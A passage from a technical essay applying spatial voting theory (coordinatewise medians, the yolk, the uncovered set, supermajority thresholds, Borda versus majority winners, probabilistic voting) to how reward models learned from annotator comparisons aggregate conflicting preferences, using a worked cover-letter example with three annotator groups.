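Voting on one dimension at a time, instead of on whole responses, can produce a stable outcome because each vote then has a median. Shepsle (1979), in *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models*, considers this approach as a reply to McKelvey. Feld and Grofman credit Kadane (1972), in *On division of the question*, and Gerald Kramer with showing that the outcome is the *coordinatewise median*, which combines the medians from each dimension.

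In the cover-letter example, the ideal levels of bluntness for groups A, B and C are 0, 12 and 0, and their ideal lengths are 0, 0 and 9. Both medians are 0, so the outcome is (0,0), group A's ideal point. Group A has only a third of the annotators, but it gets its ideal because group C wants the same bluntness and group B wants the same length.

No majority wants to change bluntness or length alone. Starting from (0,0), only group B approves of a blunter reply at (4,0), and only group C approves of a longer one at (0,3). But both groups prefer (4,3) to (0,0), because each gains more from the change it wants than it loses from the other change. Voting on each dimension separately is stable because groups B and C can't propose that trade.

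The outcome also depends on which dimensions people vote on. Suppose annotators instead vote first on bluntness plus length, roughly how demanding the reply is to read, and then on length minus bluntness. This rotates the axes by 45 degrees without changing the distance between any two responses, so every annotator's preferences stay the same. Their ideal sums are 0, 12 and 9, with a median of 9, and their ideal differences are 0, −12 and 9, with a median of 0. The two votes therefore select (4.5, 4.5), a much longer and blunter reply than (0,0).

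Average utility is −52.5 at (4.5, 4.5), compared with −75 at (0,0) and the maximum of −50 at (4,3). *Voting on multiple issues* (Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi, 2019) shows that well-chosen rotations can improve welfare in general. The US Congress also made what amounts to a 45-degree rotation in 1974, when it began to vote on a total budget and then on how to divide it, rather than only on separate areas of spending.

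Some proposals have annotators score attributes separately. If a developer then takes the majority's choice on each attribute, the result no longer depends on the order of the votes, at least when people's preferred length doesn't depend on how blunt the reply is. But it does depend on the list of attributes, which the developer usually writes. "Bluntness and length" and "demand and balance" can both describe the same set of replies, but taking the majority's choice on each attribute gives a different reply under each list. A developer who uses separate scores should therefore check whether another reasonable list would change the outcome.

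Averaging avoids this problem. If annotators report their ideal level of each attribute, the means give (4,3) on either pair of axes. But people can gain by exaggerating. If group C claimed to want a length of 18 instead of 9, the mean length would rise from 3 to 6, closer to the 9 it actually wants. The median length would stay at 0.

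## How arbitrary is majority choice when no response wins?

McKelvey's theorem proves that a chain of majority votes connects any two responses, but it doesn't prove that any procedure would follow that chain. Miller thinks the usual summary, "anything can happen", is exaggerated. In the cover-letter example, the five votes from M = (4,3) to (12,23) led outward only because we picked each proposal to keep the chain going. Any reply in the triangle ABC would have won the next vote unanimously and reversed the outward movement.

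The arbitrariness of majority choice therefore depends on which responses someone proposes and how far a single vote can move the outcome. That distance can be worked out geometrically.

### How far one vote can go

The *yolk* is the smallest circle that touches every median line. John Ferejohn, McKelvey and Edward Packel introduced it in 1984, according to Feld, Grofman and Miller. Its radius is zero if there is a majority winner, and otherwise measures how far the ideal points are from the balance a majority winner needs.

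For the three groups, the yolk is the triangle's inscribed circle, with center (3,3) and radius 3. The lines through the three sides are median lines, and no smaller circle touches all three. Every other median line passes through a corner and the interior of the triangle, so it also crosses this circle.

If the yolk has center c and radius r, and a majority prefers y to x, then y is at most 2r farther from c than x is. The median of the ideal points' projections onto the line through x and y is nearer to y than to x, and it is within r of the projection of c. Measuring from c instead of from the median changes the distances to x and y by at most r each, which gives the 2r bound.

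In the cover-letter example, one vote can therefore move the outcome outward by at most 6 units. Each of the five votes from M to (12,23) moved it outward by 2.5 to 5.5 units. If the yolk had a radius of 0.3 instead of 3, getting from M to (12,23) would take at least 35 votes.

A small yolk also makes the chain depend on very small improvements. If annotators keep the current response unless the new one is closer to their ideal by more than 2r, every successful vote brings the outcome nearer to c, so there can be no cycle. For the three groups, though, 2r is half the distance from A to B, and annotators would surely notice a much smaller change.

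*On beta-Plurality Points in Spatial Voting Games* (2020) instead uses a proportional threshold, where a challenger wins an annotator's vote only if it is closer to that annotator's ideal point than the current response by a fixed percentage. In d dimensions, some response never loses if challengers must be less than 1/√d times as far away, which means at least 29% closer in a plane and 55% closer in five dimensions. The cover-letter groups need a much smaller threshold. No challenger beats the reply (2.2, 2.6) if annotators ignore improvements of less than 12%.

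### When more annotators help

If the population is balanced, a large sample of annotators behaves almost as if it had a majority winner. *The almost surely shrinking yolk* (Tovey, 2010) shows that when a random sample is drawn from a distribution whose own yolk has radius zero, such as a normal distribution, the sample's yolk shrinks to a point with probability 1 as the sample grows. In Miller's simulations with uniform and normal distributions, the yolk for several hundred voters was about a quarter as wide as the yolk for a small committee. In the larger samples, the radius was inversely proportional to the square root of the number of voters, so four times as many voters would halve it.

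But Tovey also proves that if the population itself is unbalanced, so that its yolk has a positive radius, the sample's yolk does not shrink to zero as the sample grows. For example, three equal groups at A, B and C have a yolk of radius 3 whether there are 30 annotators or 3 million.

Clusters can also pull the yolk to one side. Miller describes 435 voters in two clusters, with 218 on the left and 217 on the right. The yolk is large and sits against the inner edge of the left cluster rather than midway between the two. If one voter moved from left to right, the yolk would jump to the inner edge of the right cluster. So to predict whether hiring more annotators would make majority choice more stable, a developer needs to know whether people's preferences form clusters.

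### Responses that another response covers

Even when every response loses to another, some have a weaker claim than others to be the majority's choice. A response y *covers* z if y beats z and everything that z beats. The *uncovered set* contains every response that no other response covers. Miller proposed it in 1980 for finite lists of options, and McKelvey extended it to the spatial model in *Covering, dominance, and institution-free properties of social change* (1986).

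In the cover-letter example, M covers B. Groups A and C prefer M to B, and any reply that beats M also beats B. M loses to other replies, such as P = (0,3), but any majority argument for B applies at least as well to M.

An uncovered response beats every rival z in at most two steps. If it does not beat z directly, it beats another response that beats z, since otherwise z would cover it.

McKelvey showed that the uncovered set contains the outcomes of two-candidate elections, cooperation in small committees, and strategic voting in legislatures. Two-candidate elections lead to outcomes in this set because, for any proposal z outside it, some proposal y beats z and every proposal that z beats, so a candidate would do better to propose y than z.

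*The Uncovered Set in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and colleagues, 1987) explains that when people vote strategically on a series of amendments, the outcome is always the last member of a chain in which each proposal beats all the earlier ones, and that no other proposal beats the whole chain. If another proposal covered the last member, it would beat the whole chain, so the last member must be uncovered.

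Annotators don't compete or look ahead, and sincere votes can lead to a response outside the uncovered set. For example, the agenda setter from group B moved the choice from M to B, even though M covers B.

Training on majority labels rewards a response for the share of opponents it beats, so a response never scores lower than one it covers, however often D draws each response (setting ties aside). Training on individual judgments doesn't guarantee this. In the earlier example with three colors, blue covers red because it beats red and also beats green, the only color that red beats, but the standard loss gives red the highest reward.

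### How much covering rules out

McKelvey proved that the uncovered set lies within 4r of c, the center of the yolk. This follows because a single majority vote can move the outcome at most 2r farther from c. If z is more than 4r from c, then everything z beats is more than 2r from c. Since c beats everything more than 2r away, it beats both z and everything z beats, so c covers z.

This result is strong when the yolk is small. If r were 0.3, every uncovered reply would be within 1.2 units of the center. For the three groups, however, the bound is a circle of radius 12, which contains the whole triangle, since even B is only 9.5 units from the center. Feld and colleagues tightened the bound to 3.7r, or 11.1 units here, but that circle still contains the whole triangle.

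They also worked out the exact uncovered set for three voters. It never extends outside the triangle, because for any reply outside there is one inside that everyone prefers. A corner is in the set only if its angle is at least 60 degrees. The angles at A, B and C are 90, 37 and 53 degrees, so only A is in the set.

Replies near B are covered if their distances from A and C add up to more than 22.3, and replies near C are covered if their distances from A and B add up to more than 23.6. Together, these regions make up about 4% of the triangle. The rest is uncovered, including both outcomes of voting on one dimension at a time, (0,0) and (4.5, 4.5).

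For these groups, covering adds little to the requirement that no alternative should be better for everyone. It rules out a very long, blunt reply but leaves open most of the choices the groups disagree about. Three groups are close to the worst case, and for an equilateral triangle the uncovered set is the entire triangle. Adding annotators doesn't change this if they fall into three tight clusters.

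### Requiring more than a bare majority

Another reply to the instability theorems is to require a larger majority to replace the current response. The economist Joseph Greenberg proved in 1979 that, in d dimensions, some response is always unbeaten if a challenger needs more than d/(d + 1) of the votes. This holds for any distribution of ideal points, but the required share rises with the number of dimensions, from two thirds in two dimensions to five sixths in five.

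*Ideology and existence of 50%-majority equilibria in multidimensional spatial voting models* (Crès and Ünver, 2005) describes the worst case. In d dimensions, it has d + 1 equal groups whose ideal points are the corners of a simplex, which is a triangle when d = 2. For any response inside the simplex, any d of the groups can agree on another response that they all prefer. The cover-letter example is this worst case in two dimensions, so every reply in the triangle loses to some other reply by a two-thirds majority.

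In *On 64%-Majority Rule*, Caplin and Nalebuff (1988) showed that a much lower threshold is enough if people's ideal points are spread out without separate clusters. They restrict both individual preferences and how those preferences are distributed. Euclidean preferences meet the first restriction. For the second, Crès and Ünver require that the ideal points fill a bounded convex region and that some positive power of their density is concave. Such a density cannot have two peaks with a dip between them. In *Aggregation and Social Choice*, Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) prove under broader conditions that the mean voter's favorite response is unbeatable under a 64% majority rule.

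The simplest case is a population spread evenly over a convex region, where the threshold is

1 − (d/(d + 1))^d

This value comes from Grünbaum's inequality, a theorem about volumes that is the starting point of *Grünbaum's inequality for sections* (2017). A challenger wins the votes on its side of a line (or a plane, in three dimensions) that passes between it and the mean. Moving that line back to the mean can only add votes to the challenger's side. By Grünbaum's inequality, any cut through the mean leaves at least (d/(d + 1))^d of the region on each side, so the challenger's share is at most 1 − (d/(d + 1))^d.

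| Dimensions | Threshold for any distribution | Threshold for an even spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| 3 | 75% | 57.8% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 59.8% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 61.4% |
| Limit | 100% | 63.2% |

The limit in the last column is 1 − 1/e, which rounds up to the 64% in the theorem. Other densities that meet the condition have thresholds between the value for an even spread and this limit.

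In the cover-letter example, M is the mean of the ideal points, but P beats it with 67% of the votes. The theorem doesn't cover this case because the ideal points are at three separate corners and don't fill a convex region. If the same number of annotators were spread evenly over the triangle, the mean would still be M, but no challenger could get more than 56% of the votes. The theorem therefore applies to people whose preferences vary gradually, and its bound may fail for distinct groups with few people between them.

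Crès and Ünver give a reason why even the worst case may be less serious in practice. They suppose that there are many issues but that candidates' platforms vary in only a few dimensions, because ideology ties the issues together. If those few dimensions run in random directions through the space of all issues, the mean almost surely becomes the winner under simple majority rule as the number of issues and groups grows. A language model's responses might also vary in fewer dimensions than people's preferences do, but those dimensions depend on the model's training, and nothing ensures that their directions are random with respect to what people disagree about.

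A developer could apply a supermajority rule by replacing its current model only when, say, 64% of annotators prefer the new one's responses. If the annotators were like the three groups, this would not prevent the decline from M to (12,23), because every vote along the way was 67% to 33%. Requiring 70% would block the first replacement. But it would also block the replacement of any other reply in the triangle, so a developer that started at B would stay there, even though two thirds of its annotators prefer M.

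## Where in the space of responses does the learned reward peak?

A reward model gives every response a score, so at least one response scores highest even when every response loses a majority vote to some other response. With the standard loss, the top response is the one with the highest Borda score. In the spatial model, we can locate it from the annotators' ideal points alone if annotators make no mistakes and the comparisons are spread evenly over the whole space.

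### Counting the responses that each annotator prefers

An annotator prefers a response to y exactly when it is closer than y to the annotator's ideal point xᵢ, so the preferred responses fill a ball centered at xᵢ with y on its surface. The ball is a disk in a plane and an interval on a line.

*The Borda count in n-dimensional issue space* (Feld and Grofman, 1988) defines the *inverse Borda count* of y as the total volume of these balls, one for each annotator. The Borda winner has the smallest inverse count. Counting the responses that beat y, rather than the ones y beats, keeps the count finite in an unbounded space.

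A ball of radius ρ in d dimensions has volume V_d ρ^d, where V_d is a constant (2 on a line, π in a plane). Suppose D draws responses evenly from a region of volume |R| that contains all the balls. With n annotators, the average win rate of y is then

Borda(y) = 1 − (V_d / |R|) · (1/n) Σᵢ ‖y − xᵢ‖^d

Only the sum depends on y. This gives Feld and Grofman's theorem that the Borda winner in d dimensions is the response that minimizes the sum of the dth powers of its distances to the ideal points.

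Feld and Grofman proved this about voters. Applying it to a learned reward also requires the result that a reward trained with the Bradley–Terry loss ranks responses by Borda score. That result holds only under the conditions given earlier, and its proof covers a finite number of responses, so we can think of the space as a very fine grid.

Feld and Grofman show that the region can be finite, as long as it includes, for each annotator, the ball around their ideal point that reaches the most distant of the other ideal points. Every annotator prefers any response between the ideal points to a response outside all these balls, so the outside response adds the same number of wins to each response between the ideal points.

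Even so, the region is large. For the three groups, it consists of a disk of radius 12 around A and disks of radius 15 around B and C. It includes replies more than twice as blunt as group B wants and more than twice as long as group C wants. The triangle ABC covers less than 5% of it, so annotators would spend most of their time on replies that nobody would choose. A language model's samples are usually more concentrated, which can move the peak.

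### Median, mean and midpoint

On a line (d = 1), the Borda winner minimizes the sum of plain distances, which puts it at the median. The median is also the majority winner, so the two rules agree.

This agreement depends on every point on the line being available. In the earlier example with three colors, everyone's preferences are single-peaked if we order the colors blue, red, green. Blue is the majority winner, but red has the highest Borda score. Feld and Grofman give a similar example with five voters and three options.

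In a plane, the Borda winner minimizes the sum of squared distances to the ideal points, so it is their mean. At a distance e from the mean, the inverse count is nπe² higher than at the mean. The reward therefore ranks all responses by their distance from the mean, just as it would if a single annotator whose ideal point was the mean had made every comparison.

For the three groups, the reward peaks at M = (4,3). Two of the groups prefer the gentler reply P = (0,3) to M, but M gets the higher reward because the responses that annotators prefer to M cover a total area of 150π, compared with 198π for P.

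With more than two dimensions, ideal points farther from the peak get more weight. Setting the derivative of the sum to zero shows that the peak is a weighted mean of the ideal points, where each annotator's weight is proportional to their distance from the peak raised to the power d − 2, and d is the number of dimensions. In a plane, all the weights are equal. In three dimensions, an annotator twice as far away has twice the weight, and in five dimensions eight times the weight.

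As d grows, the largest distance increasingly dominates the sum in Feld and Grofman's formula, so the peak approaches the point with the smallest maximum distance to any ideal point. This is the center of the smallest ball that contains all the ideal points. They don't discuss this case themselves.

Suppose the cover-letter replies also vary in other qualities, such as formality, and all three groups want the same level of each. The ideal points still form the same triangle, in a space with more axes. The peak has the agreed level of each extra quality, and its bluntness and length are as follows.

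| Dimensions | Peak | Distance to A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (4, 3) | 5.0 | 8.5 | 7.2 |
| 3 | (4.59, 3.17) | 5.6 | 8.1 | 7.4 |
| 5 | (5.03, 3.42) | 6.1 | 7.8 | 7.5 |
| 10 | (5.38, 3.74) | 6.6 | 7.6 | 7.5 |
| 100 | (5.87, 4.33) | 7.3 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Limit | (6, 4.5) | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

The limit is the midpoint between B and C, which is equally far from all three groups. Although no group's preferences change, group A loses the most from the extra dimensions, since its distance from the top response rises from 5 to 7.5.

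### Why dimensions that nobody disagrees about matter

The cause is easier to see if the groups disagree only about length. Suppose two groups want a length of 0 and the third wants 9. We can compare the inverse counts of replies with lengths 0 and 3.

If replies vary only in length, the reply of length 0 is ideal for two groups, and the third group prefers any reply in an interval of width 18 to it, for a total of 18. For the reply of length 3, the intervals of replies that the groups prefer to it have widths 6, 6 and 12, for a total of 24. The reply of length 0 has the higher Borda score because its total is smaller.

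If replies also vary in formality, and everyone wants the same level, the balls become disks. The total area is 81π for length 0 and 9π + 9π + 36π = 54π for length 3. The longer reply now has the smaller total, and so the higher score.

The difference comes from comparisons with replies that have the wrong formality. The third group finds a reply of length 0 so short that it would accept a very large error in formality to get a better length, so it votes against that reply in many comparisons. The other two groups find a length of 3 only slightly too long, so they would accept only a small error in formality to avoid it. Green's position similarly measured strength of preference in the color example.

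More dimensions make this measure more extreme. If a share p of annotators want a length of 0 and the rest want 9, with p at least one half, the peak for d ≥ 2 is at a length of

9 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^(1/(d − 1)))

| Dimensions | Peak if two thirds want 0 | Peak if 90% want 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Limit | 4.5 | 4.5 |

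The majority winner has length 0 in every row. Feld and Grofman derive the move from the median to the mean when voters' ideal points lie on a line but the alternatives fill a plane. The later rows follow from the same theorem. In five dimensions, a 10% minority moves the peak more than a third of the way toward the minority's ideal point. As the number of dimensions goes to infinity, group sizes stop affecting where the peak lies.

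How much this rule protects whoever is worst off depends on how many unrelated qualities the responses vary in. That makes it hard to defend the rule by appealing to that protection, even though some people would welcome a rule that protects the worst off. Each of these qualities has its full effect only if the compared responses vary widely in it, so a developer who stopped sampling replies with odd levels of formality would reduce the minority's influence over length, probably without realizing it.

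The exact position of the peak may also be hard to learn from real data. Suppose D is uniform over the smallest box that contains all the necessary balls for the three groups. In two dimensions, (4,3) wins 90% of its comparisons and A wins 86%. In five dimensions, almost every opponent is terrible, so the peak at (5.03, 3.42) wins 99.76% and (4,3) wins 99.73%. Telling these two apart by win rate alone would take more than 200,000 comparisons of each. With less data, the peak's position would depend heavily on how the reward model generalizes between similar responses.

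### How far the peak can be from the majority's choice

The peak always lies in the *convex hull* of the ideal points, the smallest convex region that contains them all. For the three groups, this is the triangle. The peak can't be outside the hull because the nearest point in the hull would be closer to every annotator's ideal point, which makes every ball smaller. With evenly spread comparisons, the reward therefore can't peak at a reply like (12,23), which the chain of majority votes reached.

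The peak also coincides with the majority winner if the ideal points are symmetric around a center, as in a normal distribution. The sum of distances to the power d is then symmetric around that center, and because the sum is convex, its minimum is there in any number of dimensions.

Without that symmetry, the two usually differ in two or more dimensions, even when a majority winner exists. A majority winner depends on the directions in which the annotators' ideal points lie, while the Borda winner also depends on how far away they are.

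In the earlier example of five annotators, one is at the center and the others are 10 units to the north, south, east and west. Both rules choose the center. If the eastern annotator's ideal point moves to 1,000 units east, the center is still the majority winner, because that point is still directly opposite the western one. But the mean, and so the peak of the reward in a plane, moves 198 units east, and four of the five annotators would strongly prefer the center to this new peak.

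Whether this is a failure depends on what the distances mean. If the eastern annotator cares that much more, moving the response could be reasonable. If this person has an unusual ideal point but cares about as much as anyone else, the move gives the other four a much worse response.

When there is no majority winner, the center of the yolk is a natural substitute, but Feld and Grofman show that the Borda winner can also be far from it. They add pairs of voters on opposite sides of the yolk's center, which barely changes the yolk but can move the mean almost anywhere in the convex hull. For the three groups, the yolk's center happens to be close to the Borda winner. It is at (3,3), 1 unit from the peak in two dimensions and 3.4 units from the limit for many dimensions.

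Feld and Grofman also cite research finding that the Copeland winner is almost always close to the center of the yolk. Training on majority labels ranks responses by Copeland's rule, so it should be less sensitive to a few distant ideal points than training on individual judgments. In the example with five annotators, training on majority labels would keep the peak at the center.

### How often the two rules agree in simulations

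Voting researchers have used simulated electorates to estimate how often Borda count picks the majority winner from a short list of candidates. Chamberlin and Cohen (1978) compared voting rules this way in *Toward Applicable Social Choice Theory*. Hayes (1987) describes the design and reports the percentages in *Efficiency Comparisons of Voting Systems with Strategic Voting*.

Chamberlin and Cohen placed 21 or 1,000 voters and four candidates in a space with four issues. They drew each voter's position on the first issue from a normal distribution and got each later position by adding random noise to the previous one, which made the issues correlated. They generated the candidates the same way, but with three different amounts of spread. Merrill (1984) drew 201 voters and five candidates from multivariate normal distributions and varied the number of issues.

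The table gives the percentage of majority winners that Borda count selected. The last three columns show how spread out the candidates were compared with the voters.

| Study | Voters | Issues | Less spread | Equal spread | More spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chamberlin and Cohen | 21 | 4 | 83% | 83% | 92% |
| Chamberlin and Cohen | 1,000 | 4 | 85% | 86% | 97% |
| Merrill | 201 | 2 | 86% | 89% | – |
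| Merrill | 201 | 4 | 88% | 92% | – |

These figures leave out the few elections without a majority winner. In Chamberlin and Cohen's simulations, 92% to 100% of elections had one, and in Merrill's at least 98% did. Merrill's rows are for uncorrelated issues. For correlated issues, Accurate Democracy's *Comparison of Voting Systems* gives slightly lower figures from Merrill's later work, between 84% and 89%.

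Borda count did much better than plurality voting, in which each person votes only for their favorite. In Chamberlin and Cohen's simulations with 1,000 voters and candidates close to the center, plurality picked the majority winner only 27% of the time. Borda count's mistakes were also fairly mild. Accurate Democracy reports that, in the same setting, Borda count chose the candidate nearest the center of the electorate 81% of the time and the second nearest 17% of the time. Majority rule chose the nearest 87% of the time.

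Both studies drew voters from normal distributions, which are symmetric, so they don't show that a reward model generally finds the majority's favorite about nine times in ten. With symmetric voters, a large enough population and comparisons spread evenly over the whole space, the two rules would agree exactly. The simulated disagreements therefore come from the limited number of voters and the few randomly placed candidates. Neither study tested lopsided populations, where the mean and the majority winner are far apart, or populations like the three groups, which have no majority winner in the full space.

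Dai and Fleisig noted that the number of candidates differs too. Merrill also ran simulations in which 25 voters ranked the candidates at random, with no spatial structure, and Hayes reports that agreement in these simulations fell from 91% with three candidates to 84% with ten. In a spatial model with a majority winner, adding evenly spread candidates should instead move agreement toward 100% if the mean and the majority winner coincide, and toward zero if they don't.

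More recent simulations include less regular electorates. *Electoral Systems Simulator* (Mukherjee, 2026) placed 5,000 or 6,000 voters and five to eight candidates in a plane, in eight scenarios. Borda count and the Schulze method, which elects the majority winner whenever there is one, gave identical outcomes in three scenarios: a single central cluster of voters, a skewed electorate and a dominant party. Mukherjee explains this by saying that the rules generally tend to agree when a majority winner exists and preferences are roughly single-peaked. But the rules disagree in the color example, which meets both conditions, so agreement must also depend on where the candidates are.

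*Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (2026) uses one-dimensional models in which preferences are only approximately single-peaked and some voters don't rank every candidate. With these more realistic voters, Borda count sometimes has a stronger moderating effect than rules that always elect the majority winner. So even in one dimension, a short list of candidates and imperfect ballots can lead two rules to choose different winners, though they would agree exactly if every point on the line were available.

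## When does the learned reward track average utility?

For the three groups, the reward peaks at M = (4,3), the response with the highest average utility, if comparisons cover the plane evenly. This does not hold if responses vary only in length, or if they vary in three or more qualities.

An identity from Siththaranjan and colleagues explains why. Let Fᵢ(u) be the share of responses drawn from D that give annotator i a utility below u, with ties counting half. For n annotators,

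Borda(y) = (1/n) Σᵢ Fᵢ(uᵢ(y))

The Borda score averages each annotator's percentile for y, while average utility averages uᵢ(y) itself. If an annotator's utilities are roughly normally distributed, percentiles change little with utility at either extreme. A reply two standard deviations above that annotator's average is at the 98th percentile, so raising it to four adds only about 2 percentile points.

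In the college-admissions example, suppose 80% of customers have high incomes and lose 1 unit of utility when the assistant mentions Pell Grants, while the other 20% gain 20 units because they need the money. Mentioning the grants raises average utility by 3.2 units. But if annotators compare only a response with the mention and one without, each person's preferred response falls at their 75th percentile and the other at their 25th, however strong the preference. Averaging these percentiles gives the mention 0.35 and the omission 0.65, the same scores as if low-income customers gained only 1 unit. However, Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, so muting strong preferences isn't always a fault.

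In that example, the majority prefers the response with the lower average utility. But the learned reward can rank responses differently from average utility even when the majority prefers the response with the higher average in every pair. In the color example, suppose the three blue supporters get utilities of 10 from blue, 1 from red and 0 from green, while the two red supporters get 2 from red, 1 from green and 0 from blue. Average utility is 6 for blue, 1.4 for red and 0.4 for green, which matches the majority's order. Red still has the highest Borda score, so the learned reward ranks it first.

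Siththaranjan and colleagues tested whether a reward trained on simulated comparisons tracks average utility. Each response was a number a between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, everyone's utility was a. From 0.8 up, half of people got 2a and the other half got 0, so average utility was still a and was highest at a = 1. The Borda score rose to 0.9 as a approached 0.8, dropped to 0.45 at 0.8, and then rose only to 0.55 at a = 1. The learned reward closely followed the Borda score, not average utility.

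Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, found a similar gap in a Pew survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. They estimated utilities for three political groups and treated the four answers as responses. The Borda winner was an answer that was only the second or third choice of each group, while average utility favored "not at all likely". Changing D could change the Borda winner in 136 of 1,519 Pew questions.

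In the spatial model, percentiles can also exaggerate strong preferences. When comparisons are evenly spread, the responses an annotator prefers to y fill a ball, so the percentile points lost grow in proportion to the utility loss raised to the power d/2. If the utility loss is four times as large, the percentile loss is twice as large on a line, four times as large in a plane, and sixteen times as large in four dimensions. The reward tracks average utility in a plane because the two losses are proportional there.

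### Disagreement that behaves like noise

Siththaranjan and colleagues also give a condition under which the reward ranks responses by average utility. Annotator i's utility for y is the average ū(y) plus a personal deviation εᵢ(y). The deviations must be independent across responses and have the same distribution for every response, and small differences between them must be possible. Annotator i prefers y to z when εᵢ(z) − εᵢ(y) is less than ū(y) − ū(z). The difference in deviations has the same distribution for every pair, so y's win rate against z depends only on the gap in average utility and rises with it. The Borda score therefore follows average utility for any D.

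Momentary misjudgments might fit this condition, because misreading one reply need not affect how someone reads the next. Spatial disagreement does not fit it. With squared distances and a mean ideal point x̄,

εᵢ(y) = 2(xᵢ − x̄)·y + cᵢ

where cᵢ is the same for every response. For group B, xᵢ − x̄ is (8,−3), so each extra unit of bluntness adds 16 to the deviation and each extra unit of length subtracts 6. The deviation is −23 at M, −69 at A and −87 at P = (0,3). If we know that someone likes one gentle reply less than most people do, we can predict the same of other gentle replies.

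The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the reward also tracks average utility in the evenly covered plane.

### Mistakes can reveal strength of preference

So far, the annotators in the spatial examples have always picked the reply nearer to their ideal point. Real annotators make mistakes, probably more often when two replies are almost equally good. A common model applies the Bradley–Terry formula to each person separately, so that annotator i picks y over z with probability

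σ(η(uᵢ(y) − uᵢ(z)))

where η measures how reliably choices follow utility. For small t, σ(t) is close to 1/2 + t/4. If η is small enough for this approximation to hold for every pair that D can produce, then

P(y≻z) ≈ 1/2 + (η/4)(ū(y) − ū(z))

The reward then ranks responses by average utility for any D and any number of dimensions. With squared distances, it is highest at the mean of people's ideal points. As η grows, each person's choice probabilities approach 0 or 1, and the pooled win rate again depends only on how many people prefer each response.

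M and P illustrate the change. Groups A and C each prefer P by 16 units, and group B prefers M by 80.

| η | Groups A and C pick M | Group B picks M | Pooled win rate of M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 46% | 69% | 54% |
| 0.03 | 38% | 92% | 56% |
| 0.1 | 17% | 99.97% | 45% |
| 0.3 | 1% | 100% | 34% |
| No mistakes | 0% | 100% | 33% |

M stays ahead until η reaches about 0.068, when groups A and C pick P 75% of the time. At η = 0.01, the majority cycle among M, P and Q = (2,0) disappears. M beats P and Q, and Q narrowly beats P, which matches the order of their average utilities.

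This works because mistakes are more common when the options are close. Replacing a fixed share of all judgments with coin flips, as in the earlier discussion of inconsistent annotators, would leave every majority the same. It also takes a lot of data. Distinguishing M's lead over P from a tie by two standard errors takes about 740 comparisons at η = 0.01 and about 62,000 at η = 0.001.

The reward's peak also moves as η changes. Suppose that replies vary only in length, D covers all lengths evenly, and two groups want a length of 0 while the third wants 9. When η is 0.01, the reward peaks at 3.1, close to the mean preferred length of 3. It peaks at 1.3 when η is 0.25 and at 0.7 when η is 1, and approaches the median preferred length of 0 as η increases further.

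A larger worry is that η may differ between people. Choices depend only on the product of η and utility, so doubling a person's reliability η has the same effect on their choices as doubling the strength of their preferences. When the ηᵢ are small but unequal, the reward tracks the average of ηᵢuᵢ. A careful annotator with weak preferences could therefore influence the reward more than a hasty one with strong preferences.

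### The mean voter in elections

Political scientists found a similar shift from the median to the mean when they added uncertainty to spatial models of elections. *Candidate Objectives and Electoral Equilibrium* (Duggan, 2004) surveys these models. In one of them, two candidates choose positions to maximize their expected votes, and each voter has a random bias toward one candidate, unrelated to the candidates' positions. If the biases have a logistic distribution, vote probabilities follow the formula above.

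In any equilibrium away from the edge of the policy space, both candidates take the position that maximizes the sum of voters' utilities. If utility loss is squared distance, this position is the mean of the voters' ideal points. Duggan credits this "mean voter" theorem to Melvin Hinich, who called the median voter result "an artifact" in the subtitle of *Equilibrium in spatial voting* (1977). Duggan disagrees, because no equilibrium in fixed positions exists when voters are almost certain to choose the nearer candidate. Candidates then randomize, and in one dimension their positions converge to the median as the uncertainty disappears.

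The theorem assumes that voters are equally likely to be unbiased. *Probabilistic Voting in the Spatial Model of Elections* (Banks and Duggan) proves more general results in which equilibria maximize a weighted sum of utilities. Similarly, a learned reward gives more weight to reliable annotators.

Reward training needs more noise than an election does to reach the mean. In equilibrium, the two candidates take the same position, and that position depends on how voters react to small differences between them. A learned reward also depends on comparisons between very different responses, so η must be small relative to those differences too.

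The outcome also depends on how utility affects choice probabilities. In *Electoral outcomes with probabilistic voting and Nash social welfare maxima*, Coughlin and Nitzan (1981) model a voter with positive utilities v(y) and v(z) as choosing y with probability v(y)/(v(y) + v(z)). Candidates then maximize the product of utilities, which favors positions that leave nobody with very little utility. This is consistent with Hinich's result because the formula equals σ(log v(y) − log v(z)), and maximizing a sum of logarithms is the same as maximizing a product. We cannot determine from choice probabilities whether v or log v is the right measure of how well off someone is. Duggan likewise says there is "no special moral basis" for comparing people's utilities in this way.

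### The same win rates with different averages

For any fixed η, pooled comparisons can't identify average utility. Suppose two populations of five people compare y with z. In the first, one person picks y 90% of the time and the other four pick it 40% of the time. In the second, one person picks y 10% of the time and the other four pick it 60% of the time. Averaged across people, both populations pick y 50% of the time. With η = 1, each person's utility gap, u(y) − u(z), is the logarithm of their odds of picking y, so the average gap is about 0.12 in the first population and −0.12 in the second.

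| | Gap for one person | Gap for each of the other four | Average gap | Pooled win rate of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First population | 2.20 | −0.41 | 0.12 | 50% |
| Second population | −2.20 | 0.41 | −0.12 | 50% |

Response y has the higher average utility in the first population, and z has the higher average utility in the second. If a different anonymous person makes each comparison, the results from both populations look like fair coin flips, so we can't tell the populations apart, however much data we collect.

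Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that average utility cannot be identified when annotators make no mistakes, and Shirali and colleagues extended the proof to continuous choice models such as the logistic model. Halpern and colleagues note an exception when choice probabilities are exactly linear in utility differences. The logistic model is almost linear when η is small, which is why the error disappears as η approaches zero.

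### How much average utility can be lost

A method that can't always find the best response might still guarantee a good one. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this guarantee by *distortion*, which is the highest average utility of any response divided by the average utility of the method's choice, in the worst case over all populations. They assume unlimited comparisons, utilities between 0 and 1, and annotators who follow the logistic model. A distortion of 2 guarantees at least half of the best average utility.

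If each annotator makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

K(η) = (η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

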